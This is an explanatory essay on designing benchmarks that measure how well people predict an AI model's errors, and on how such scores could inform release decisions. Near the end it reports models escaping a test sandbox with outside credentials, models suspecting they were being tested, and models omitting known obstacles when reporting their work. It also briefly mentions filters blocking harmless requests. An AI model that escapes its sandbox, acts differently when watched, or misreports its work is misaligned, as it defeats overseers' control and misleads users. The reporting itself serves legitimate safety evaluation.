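Researchers have collected human predictions in several ways, and the method they choose limits what the results can show. In one of the earliest studies, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 people answered trivia questions in sets of 12. After each set, they estimated how many questions another person or an "AI system" had got right. The table compares this experiment with four others.

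| Study | What people predict | Number of tasks | Payment for accuracy | Person arm | Model | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vafa and colleagues | Whether a model will answer a question correctly | 79 | None (flat $2.50) | Two tasks only | Hypothetical | Answers of eight models, checked against benchmark keys |
| Dreyfuss and Raux | Whether ChatGPT will solve a problem | 414 problems in one subject | Better chance of a prize | Yes | Named | One run of ChatGPT 3.5 per problem |
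| He and colleagues | A chatbot's average choice | 9 economic decisions, plus one new one | 10 cents if within 10% | Yes, eight months later | Real but unnamed | Average of repeated queries to GPT-4o |
| *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* | Whether an assistant's next answer will be right | 3 | Performance bonus of up to £3 | No | Simulated | Answers scripted to be right 30%, 60% or 90% of the time |
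| Kelly and colleagues | A score out of 12 | 4 trivia topics | Bonus of up to $2 | Yes | Real but unnamed | Models chosen to match people's accuracy |

A benchmark meant to inform deployment would need many tasks, payment for accurate predictions, a full person arm and repeated runs of a named model. No study in the table combines all four.

### Which questions people see

Most random pairs in the 79-task survey left beliefs unchanged, so Vafa and colleagues had good reason to look for more informative ones. But when a survey includes some pairs more often than others, its averages no longer describe the whole pool. Researchers can correct for this by recording each pair's probability of selection and weighting each response by 1 divided by that probability. A response to a pair with a 1 in 18 chance of selection then counts 18 times.

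Suppose a pool contains 10,000 pairs, and a program flags 1,000 of them as likely to change beliefs. The researchers survey 500 flagged pairs and 500 unflagged ones.

| | Pairs in the pool | Pairs surveyed | Weight | Changed beliefs | Weighted changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 500 | 2 | 300 | 600 |
| Others | 9,000 | 500 | 18 | 50 | 900 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,000 | | 350 | 1,500 |

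In the raw data, 35% of pairs change beliefs. Weighting gives 1,500 out of 10,000, or 15%, which is the correct rate for this pool. The weighted estimate has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points, slightly larger than the 1.1 points from a random sample of the same size, but the researchers have 350 belief changes to study instead of about 150.

The paper on the 79-task survey doesn't give enough detail to calculate these weights. After the first stage, "the majority" of pairs came from the top tenth of the program's ranking. If that means 60%, a pair in the top tenth was about 13 times as likely to appear as a pair outside it. If it means 90%, it was 81 times as likely. Weighting also can't correct for pairs that had no chance of selection, so the 492 test pairs, which came only from the extremes of the ranking, can't represent ordinary pairs.

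Weighting makes the results representative only of the pool of questions the researchers started with. If a tenth of that pool is about law but users rarely ask about law, the researchers need a second set of weights based on what users ask.

### Asking for a probability, and paying for it

Yes-or-no answers are quick to collect, but they reflect both what people believe about a model and how cautious they are. Two people who both give a model a 70% chance of succeeding will answer "Would you rely on it?" differently if one has a deployment threshold of 50% and the other 80%. A stated probability lets researchers apply any threshold later. People's choices follow their stated beliefs only loosely, so it makes sense to ask for the probability first and then the decision.

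Asking people how predictable a system seems is no substitute for testing how accurately they predict it. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, developed a six-item questionnaire with statements such as "There is a consistent pattern in the system's behavior" and tested it on 200 people who used a program that classified the sentiment of texts. Adding explanations changed how predictable the program felt but not how accurately people predicted it. Making the program more random made predictions worse, but people didn't feel that it had become less predictable. A company that measured only perceived predictability would have missed this drop in accuracy.

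Payment can encourage people to think harder, but the payment rule has to reward honest predictions. Under the binarized scoring rule, a common method, the chance of winning a fixed prize is 1 minus the prediction's squared error (its Brier score), so people have the best chance of winning when they report what they believe. Someone who says 70% has a 91% chance of the prize if the model is right and a 51% chance if it is wrong. A person who dislikes risk might hedge if the rule paid varying amounts of money, but she has no reason to hedge when she can only win the prize or not win it.

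The reward for precision is small. If someone who believes the probability is 70% carelessly reports 80%, her overall chance of winning falls by only one percentage point.

He et al. used a simpler rule, paying people for any prediction within 10% of the chatbot's average choice. This rule is easy to explain, but it rewards people for naming the most likely value and doesn't measure how sure they are. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance that the chatbot gives away 50 tokens and a 40% chance that it gives away none should answer 50, even though the average of her beliefs is 30.

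A payment rule like this works only if respondents understand it, and these studies give only indirect evidence about whether they do. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, 18 of 293 people failed the comprehension checks, and many of those who passed still gave illogical answers when asked what they would believe after one more success or failure. A formula with squared errors is presumably harder to understand. Researchers could test understanding directly by adding a few items with known odds under the same payment rule, such as the chance that a fair die shows a six. Anyone who answers 50% has misunderstood something. It may also help to tell people that honest answers give them the best chance of the prize, and to show the formula only to those who want it.

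The analysis can use the Brier score, which stays finite without any adjustment when someone says 100% and is wrong. The logarithmic score is infinite in that case, and such certainty was common in the predictions about ChatGPT and school mathematics.

Task order should vary between respondents because beliefs carry over from one task to the next. With three tasks, researchers can use all six possible orders, as Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju did. There are far too many possible orders for 20 tasks, so the practical choice is to randomize the order separately for each respondent.

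### Who answers, and whether a person answers at all

The best respondents are the people who will use the model, because experience with AI affects predictions and a general sample may have a different mix of experience. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, participants' starting beliefs, formed before they saw the assistant answer anything, were about 2.3 points higher for each extra point on a scale of AI literacy. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* also found hints that familiarity with AI matters.

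The general public is a reasonable sample for a consumer chatbot. For a tool that summarises medical notes, the people whose beliefs matter are doctors and nurses, who also know which notes are difficult. They cost more to recruit, so a sensible compromise is to ask a smaller group of them the same questions as a general sample and measure how the answers differ.

Respondents to online surveys may also use AI to complete them, which is a bigger problem for a benchmark of human predictions than for most surveys. If a respondent asks one chatbot to predict another, the dataset will contain the chatbot's prediction instead of hers. If she puts the question to the model under test, she can judge its answer instead of predicting how it will perform. Paying respondents for accuracy makes both more tempting.

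Dreyfuss and Raux took several precautions against cheating. They showed their mathematics problems as screenshots so that people couldn't copy the text, and paid only 5 cents for each correct answer on the initial test. Afterwards they asked about outside help and excluded the 2% who admitted to it. They had collected ChatGPT's answers before it could process images, but chatbots now can, so screenshots are a weak barrier. The 2% is also only a lower limit on cheating, because some people may not have admitted it. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju removed 35 of 293 submissions (12%) for breaking integrity rules, for example by trying to get solutions from the survey's underlying software.

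Researchers could have a few hundred people answer under supervision and compare their predictions with those from the online sample. If the online predictions are much more accurate, or suspiciously alike, the online participants probably had outside help.

### Fifteen answers from one person

Someone who thinks AI can do almost anything will give high probabilities to all 15 of her questions. The first few answers reveal her optimism, and the rest add less information about people in general than answers from new respondents would. Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect,

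1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of answers per person and ρ is the correlation between answers from the same person. With 15 answers each and an assumed correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 14 × 0.1 = 2.4. The 18,972 answers in the 79-task survey then carry about as much information as 7,900 independent ones, and margins of error are about 55% wider than a simple calculation would suggest.

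The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption. At 0.05 the equivalent number would be about 11,200, and at 0.3 about 3,600. The correlation is probably lower for changes in belief than for the beliefs themselves, because subtracting a person's first answer from their second removes much of their general optimism.

Asking each person fewer questions reduces the loss. If each person gave three answers, the same total would be worth about 15,800 independent answers, but the researchers would need five times as many people, and each of them would have to read the instructions.

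Correlation among each person's errors causes the most trouble in small studies. In a pilot for *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), seven doctoral students each predicted 20 benchmark scores from written descriptions. Their average error was 19.6 points, compared with 21.7 for a forecast that always gave the mean. If the correlation among each student's errors were 0.1, the 140 predictions would provide about as much information as 48 independent ones, and one unusually good student could explain much of the difference.

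Repeated questions cause the same problem as repeated people. In the mathematics experiment, 911 people made thousands of predictions about ChatGPT, but these concerned only 414 results. More respondents would give a better estimate of what people believe about those problems, but no more information about which problems ChatGPT fails. The analysis therefore has to account for both kinds of repetition.

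### What counts as a right answer

A prediction needs to be about a named version of a model, on a known date, with known tools. Dreyfuss and Raux tested ChatGPT in August 2023. The experiment's public registration, *Human learning about AI performance* (Raux, 2023), lists 29 November to 31 December as the planned survey dates. People who had used ChatGPT in December may have been predicting the performance of a newer version than the one tested.

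The instructions should tell respondents whether the model can search the web, because people take tools into account when they predict its performance. One respondent in the 79-task survey expected the model to do badly because the answers to both questions could be found online. That reasoning makes sense for a model that can't search the web, but very little sense for one that can.

Models can also give different answers to the same question. If a model solves a problem 60% of the time, a single run is either a success or a failure, so a person who correctly predicted 60% looks partly wrong either way. The standard error of the measured success rate is at most 16 percentage points with 10 runs and at most 5 with 100. A study plan registered in advance on the website AsPredicted, apparently for the experiment by He and colleagues, specifies 100 queries to GPT-4o per question. Repeated runs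 also show how much of people's error comes from randomness in the model, which nobody could have predicted.

The answer key can be wrong too, and MMLU's is known to contain mistakes. Such mistakes matter more as models improve. If 5% of the answers in a key are wrong, the mistakes are scattered at random, and a model's own errors never match them, the model's measured accuracy will be 95% of its true accuracy.

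| Model's true accuracy | Share of recorded failures that are really errors in the key | AUC of someone who foresees every real failure |
|---|---|---|
| 76% | 14% | 0.93 |
| 95% | 49% | 0.76 |

For the better model, about half of the recorded failures are correct answers marked wrong, so even a perfect forecaster would look mediocre. Experts should therefore check the questions that strong models appear to fail. They should also check a random sample of the questions those models appear to pass, because a model can be marked right for repeating an error in the answer key.

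Correcting the answer key doesn't help if the test has become too easy. A model that gets 99% of 500 questions right leaves only five failures to predict, so the standard error of an AUC near 0.75 is roughly 0.1, compared with about 0.03 for 100 failures. Researchers can add harder questions from the same kind of work, or include more questions that models tend to fail, provided they record the selection probabilities. They shouldn't add questions so obscure that no user would ask them.

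Long tasks for agents often have no single right answer. If an agent reorganises a company's files, someone has to decide whether the result is acceptable. Three reviewers could do this by applying a written checklist without seeing the predictions. If each is right 90% of the time and they make mistakes independently, the majority is right 97% of the time. Respondents need to see the same checklist, because otherwise their predictions may be wrong only because they defined success differently. An agent can also complete the job but delete something important on the way, so respondents should predict completion and serious damage separately. These runs are slow and expensive to grade, so a benchmark of agents will probably have far fewer tasks and wider margins of error.

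### A fair comparison with people

A comparison group that predicts people's performance instead of the model's is most informative if the people and the model answer the same questions and are equally accurate on average. If the model is much more accurate, respondents may seem to misjudge it only because they expect a typical level of performance.

To match AI and human accuracy, Kelly and colleagues took the five best and five worst performers from a pilot test of 34 people, then ran several language models and chose ones with similar accuracy to each group on each topic. Participants who received no feedback expected the AI to score 3.0 points out of 12 more than they did themselves, but another person to score only 0.8 points more. Participants who saw real scores after each set adjusted quickly over the first four to six sets, but by the end of the 16 sets they still rated the more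 accurate AI about 0.6 points above equally accurate people. Because accuracy was matched, a real difference in performance can't explain this gap.

Matching topic by topic removes the unevenness that a deployment benchmark is supposed to detect. Kelly and colleagues could use a different model for each topic. But if a single model is excellent at geography and poor at arithmetic, researchers need to know whether people expect that. A benchmark for a real model should therefore match the overall average and keep the differences between topics.

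Current models outperform nearly everyone on some tests, which makes it difficult to find people who match their accuracy. Experts may be accurate enough for specialised work. If nobody is accurate enough, researchers can report the unmatched comparison alongside the difference in accuracy, but they can't attribute the whole gap in that comparison to mistaken beliefs about machines.

### New people, new tasks, new models

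Some researchers will want to train a program on the predictions, as Vafa and colleagues did with BERT, and use it in place of new respondents. They then have to show that it works for people, tasks and models it wasn't trained on. Randomly splitting the answers into training and test sets isn't enough, because the same optimistic respondent could appear in both.

The 79-task survey partly met this standard. Nobody could take the survey twice, so the test answers came from new people, but those answers covered the same collection of tasks as the training data. BERT's score therefore doesn't show how well it would predict people's beliefs about client emails. Tests of machine forecasters suggest that new material needn't be much harder to predict. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, the errors of GPT-5 and another model were only slightly larger for newly introduced datasets than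 for established ones. But those models were predicting average scores on whole benchmarks, not people's beliefs about single questions.

Researchers should also test whether human predictions are more accurate than a simple baseline, such as a forecast based only on how difficult people rate each task. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) suggests that people could use human-rated difficulty to decide which answers to reject. If the baseline does as well as people's predictions, collecting the predictions adds little to what researchers know about the model's failures, though it still shows what users expect. Researchers should check the difficulty labels too, as Yu and colleagues did when they confirmed that people found the "difficult" version of every task more effortful and took longer over it in all but one case.

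People's predictions and the models both change, so researchers should repeat the benchmark and report the two changes separately. Suppose that one year people give a model, on average, a 70% chance of answering a question correctly, and it gets 60% right. The next year they give its successor an 80% chance, and it gets 85% right. The average prediction has gone from 10 points too high to 5 points too low. People have become more confident, but the models have improved by more, so a reader who saw only the errors could wrongly conclude that people had become more cautious.

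Researchers should recruit new respondents for each round, since Kelly and colleagues found that people learn quickly from feedback. They should also keep the old model's answers, because the company may withdraw the model. They should release each prediction with a code for the person, task and trial. Biswas and colleagues could reanalyse the earlier delegation experiment because its data were in this form.

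### A specification for a new dataset

The design below is for a company that wants to know how well its intended users can predict one model's performance. The evidence supports the general approach more strongly than the specific numbers, which are judgment calls.

| Choice | Specification | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 20 tasks that users bring to a model, with 100 questions each | Judgment |
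| Sampling | Assign questions at random. If extra answers are collected adaptively, record every selection probability | Evidence: weighting needs these probabilities |
| Respondents | 2,000 intended users for the model and 1,000 for the person arm, with a supervised subsample | Evidence that experience affects beliefs; judgment on supervision |
| Answers per person | Five, each from a different task and in random order | Evidence: the design effect and carry-over between tasks |
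| Elicitation | A probability before and after one example of the model's work, then a decision to delegate or not | Evidence that beliefs alone don't determine use |
| Payment | A prize under the binarized scoring rule, with a few known-odds items to test understanding | Mathematics for the rule; judgment on the test |
| Model | A named, dated version with its tools listed, run 20 times per question | Evidence that randomness worsens predictions; judgment on naming |
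| Answer key | Expert checks of apparent failures and a sample of apparent successes; three reviewers for open-ended work | Arithmetic for the checks; judgment on the number of reviewers |
| Person arm | The same questions, answered by people with similar average accuracy | Evidence from the trivia experiment |
| Held-out data | Five tasks kept private, and new people and at least one new model for testing any trained program | Evidence that machine predictors can fail on new tasks; judgment on the number |
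| Repetition | Every six months and after each major release, with new respondents | Judgment |

If the within-person correlation is 0.1, the 10,000 predictions about the model would give about the same precision as 7,100 independent ones. At the 2024 survey's rate of about 17 cents per pair, all 15,000 predictions would cost about $2,500. Prizes, platform fees, reading time and professional respondents would raise that considerably.

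Each task would have one prediction from each of 500 people. If individual predictions have a standard deviation of 30 points, the average prediction for a task has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The model's accuracy on the same task is less certain, with a standard error of about 4 points if the task has 100 questions and the model gets 80% of them right. Adding respondents would not reduce that error, so a team with less money should cut respondents before it cuts questions.

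## What the score could add to a release decision

A developer that has collected such predictions still has to judge whether the model is ready to release for a particular use. Given who will use it and how serious a mistake would be, the model is ready if releasing it should do better than the best alternative and the risk of severe harm stays below a limit set in advance. The alternative may be an older model, a later release or people doing the work themselves.

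People's predictions of a model's errors can help estimate which questions they would hand over to it and how many of those it would get wrong. However, no single score can establish that a model is ready for release. A prediction score measures how well people foresee a model's errors, but not how many errors there are, how much harm each one does or how good the alternative is. The same model, with the same score, could be ready to draft product descriptions for an editor and far from ready to send dosage instructions to patients.

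### What developers report now

OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards, which are reports on the tests they ran on a model before release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) both include chapters on model safety, health, hallucinations and alignment, but no heading in those chapters refers to whether users can foresee the model's mistakes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 summarizes tests of weapons knowledge, AI research, cyberattacks, harmful requests and behaviour as an agent, all of which concern the model and not what its users expect. Either company may have measured user foresight in a small test that the headings and summaries leave out, but it isn't prominent in these documents.

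The companies' safety frameworks, which set capability levels that call for extra safeguards, deal with severe harm. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) assesses biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy evaluations for Opus 5.5 cover chemical and biological weapons, AI research and catastrophic misalignment. None of these categories covers an accountant's mistake in trusting a model with a tax question.

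Some existing tests come closer. OpenAI's cards for Astra and the October models include a section called "Performance in Cases Flagged by Users". Judging by the title, it uses conversations in which someone reported a problem, so it would miss errors nobody noticed. OpenAI also found that the GPT-6.2 models "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work", in a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. This matters because a user who never hears about a failure has no reason to expect the next one. But the finding covers only what the model discloses, so someone would still have to study what users conclude. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduces a benchmark about users, but it concerns their emotional reliance on the model.

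A recent update to GPT-6 Luna, the model behind free ChatGPT, shows where predictions could help. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), OpenAI changed the model to give shorter and less flattering answers. The 29 October version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model. Its score on a set of hard health questions fell from 27.2 to 22.8 out of 100.

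OpenAI may have been right to accept this trade, but that depends largely on whether free users now trust the answers less. They might, since Steyvers and colleagues found that people have less confidence in shorter explanations. But the long explanations in that study were three times the length of the short ones, while Luna's answers to the health questions became only 12% shorter. Surveying users before and after the update would have shown whether their expectations fell with accuracy.

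### Two models with the same accuracy

In this invented example, an insurance office gets 1,000 customer questions a week and can choose between two models, each of which gets 80% of them right. Model A's errors are scattered among questions that look routine, while most of Model B's are on questions that look complicated, which staff prefer to answer themselves. The office runs a prediction survey, asks staff which questions they would hand over, and grades both models on those questions.

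Each question staff keep costs $5 of their time, and they always answer correctly. Nobody checks the model's answers. The last two rows give the expected weekly loss if a wrong answer costs $6, perhaps because the customer just calls back, and if it costs $50.

| | Model A | Model B | No model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions handed over | 900 | 600 | 0 |
| Right answers | 720 | 570 | 0 |
| Wrong answers | 180 | 30 | 0 |
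| Questions staff keep | 100 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Loss at $6 per wrong answer | $1,580 | $2,180 | $5,000 |
| Loss at $50 per wrong answer | $9,500 | $3,500 | $5,000 |

If c is the cost of a wrong answer, the loss is 500 + 180c for A and 2,000 + 30c for B. The losses are equal at c = $10. Below $10, the office should choose A because it saves more staff time, even though its human-deployed performance is 80% and B's is 95%. Between $10 and $100 it should choose B, and above $100 it should use neither. The office could not have chosen between the models from a benchmark score of 80% for both, whatever the value of c.

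Errors in the survey can also change the decision. At $50, B is better than no model only if it gives fewer than 60 wrong answers. If staff handed over the same number of questions but chose them less carefully, so that 70 answers were wrong instead of 30, the office would lose $5,500 and should not have released B. A developer close to one of these limits needs a trial with real users before relying on a survey.

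### What it is worth to know where a model works

Someone who knew exactly which questions each model would get right would give it those 800 and keep the other 200, at a cost of $1,000 with either model. Any loss above $1,000 comes from not knowing which questions the model will get right. At $50 per wrong answer, this extra loss is $8,500 for A and $2,500 for B.

Gans, whose bridge illustrates the effect of uneven abilities, works out the value of this knowledge mathematically. He assumes that tasks lie along a line, with similar tasks close together, and that users' tasks come evenly from all parts of it. The right answer to each task is a number that drifts at random along the line (a Brownian motion). The AI knows the answers at points scattered at random (a Poisson process) with average density λ, and makes the best possible estimate in between. Its expected squared error on task x,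 written σ²(x), is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them. Using the AI for a task is worth

1 − σ²(x)/q

where q is the user's tolerance for error, and doing without it is worth 0.

The average of σ²(x) over all tasks is 1/(3λ). A user who knows only this average has to use the AI for everything or for nothing. Using it for everything is worth 1 − 1/R per task, where R = 3λq is her tolerance divided by the average error, so she adopts the AI if R is at least 1. A user who can see σ²(x) for each task uses the AI only where σ²(x) is no greater than q. Gans's formulas give these values:

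| R | Value per task if the AI does everything | Value per task if the user can see σ²(x) | Share of tasks she then gives the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.00 | 0.18 | 35% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.34 | 61% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 88% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 96% |

The AI is equally good in both value columns, so they differ only because of what the user knows. At R = 0.5, that knowledge makes an AI she would otherwise reject worth using for about a third of her tasks. Compared with the better of using the AI for every task or for none, the knowledge adds 0.18 in value at R = 0.5, 0.34 at R = 1 and only 0.05 at R = 2. It adds most when the AI's average quality is barely high enough to justify adoption, which is also when a release decision is hardest.

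These values depend on strong assumptions. Real tasks don't lie along a line, and no user can see a model's reliability exactly. Gans also assumes that the uninformed user knows the average error, whereas people in the experiments often held wrong beliefs about particular tasks. A user with wrong beliefs about a model's abilities can do worse than one who knows only its average error, so correcting those beliefs could be worth more than the values in the table.

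Gans also finds that the best choice between two providers can depend on the stakes. If large errors do disproportionate harm, users with a high tolerance prefer the provider with the lower average error, and users with a low tolerance may prefer one with fewer extreme errors. In the insurance office, every wrong answer did the same harm, and the choice changed because staff handed over different questions.

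### What to do about a poor score

A developer can change the model, and Gans's theory supports fixing its worst weaknesses first. In the theory, adding a known point in the middle of a gap reduces the average error in proportion to the square of the gap's length, so filling an 8-metre span of the bridge helps 16 times as much as filling a 2-metre one. A test that counted every span equally would score both improvements the same. This is a mathematical result, and nobody has yet tested it on a real model's users. Gans also points out that if people avoid a task because an older version failed at it, they don't benefit from a better version until they try the task again.

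The experiments more directly support informing users. Matching the wording of a model's explanations to its confidence helped people spot its errors, and a less human-like interface reduced over-adoption. But a lesson on a model's errors also led people to overlook its failures on moral scenarios, so a developer should test any warning before relying on it. Vafa and colleagues left the effect of such aids on human generalization to future research.

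Users also need new information after an update. Gans assumes that a new version is never worse than the old one on any task, so users' old beliefs are at worst too pessimistic. The Luna update shows that this assumption can fail. People who had learned to trust the earlier version on health questions would now trust the new one too much.

The developer's remaining option is to restrict the tasks. Anthropic already does this to prevent misuse. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model released in two forms. Fable is open to everyone but has stricter safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organizations have to apply for Mythos. When Fable blocks a request, an older Claude model answers it, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Google has instead restricted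 the users, offering its new model to cyber defenders first, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026).

These cases show that developers can restrict a model by task or by user, but not that doing so prevents ordinary mistakes. To block unreliable answers, a filter would have to do an assessor's job and recognize which questions the model will get wrong, whereas a filter for dangerous subjects only has to recognize the subject. Filters also block useful work. Anthropic accepts in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 that its filters will stop some harmless requests, and it recorded about 55% fewer blocks in early testing of the next version.

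The office can weigh this cost against the errors avoided. Suppose that 140 of Model A's 180 wrong answers concern one type of policy, and that staff give the model 250 questions about that type. Blocking those questions costs $1,250 in staff time and avoids $7,000 in errors, at $50 each. Model A's loss falls from $9,500 to $3,750, which makes using it better than using no model. If its errors were scattered across all types of policy, no such rule would work.

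### Raising the score without helping anyone

A developer could make a model more predictable by making it fail more uniformly. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right in each of ten topics, with no visible pattern to its errors. The best people can do is predict 80% every time, which gives an AUC of 0.5 and a Brier score of 0.16. The developer then makes the model fail every question in five of the topics. Once people learn this, they predict 0% there and 80% elsewhere. The AUC rises to 0.92 and the Brier score improves to 0.08, but the model now gives 400 right answers instead of 800.

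The trick would show up in benchmark accuracy, which falls from 80% to 40%, but not in human-deployed performance, which stays at 80% if people hand over only the five remaining topics. Concentrating a model's errors in recognizable topics is a real improvement if the model keeps its right answers, and the total number of useful answers distinguishes that improvement from the trick.

Lowering expectations is even easier, since it takes only a warning that the model is often wrong. If a model is right 76% of the time and a warning cuts people's belief that it will be right from 63% to 33%, its weighted generalized accuracy with a 99% threshold would rise from 0.38 to 0.66. The Brier score would get worse in this case, but when people start out overconfident, a blanket warning improves the score even under a proper rule, although it doesn't help them tell which answers are wrong. The warning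 may also put people off using the model at all. If staff at the insurance office stopped using Model B, its wrong answers would fall to zero, but the weekly loss, at $50 per error, would rise from $3,500 to $5,000.

Gans recommends reporting a model's value alongside the share of tasks people use it for, because a model can otherwise look good by refusing hard tasks. For a prediction benchmark, the developer should publish overall accuracy, the number of questions people delegated to the model, and how many of those it got right and wrong. Anyone can then decide for themselves how heavily to weigh errors.

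### Harm that users foresee, and harm they don't

A prediction benchmark counts people's correct predictions, whatever they use them for. Someone planning a cyberattack also benefits from knowing where a model is reliable, so a model with a high score could be easier to misuse. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary might use their framework for harmful purposes.

A user's prediction can also be correct even when the agent takes unauthorised actions. Anthropic tested models on more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, which is a closed test environment. The models could complete most of the tasks only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. These rates don't apply to ordinary work, because the tests encouraged escape. But a user who predicted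 that the agent would finish its task would have been right in some of the runs where it broke the rules.

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were also more likely than other recent Claude models to express suspicion that they were being tested. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. If researchers graded human predictions only against test results, people could predict those results accurately and still be wrong about how a model behaves in real use.
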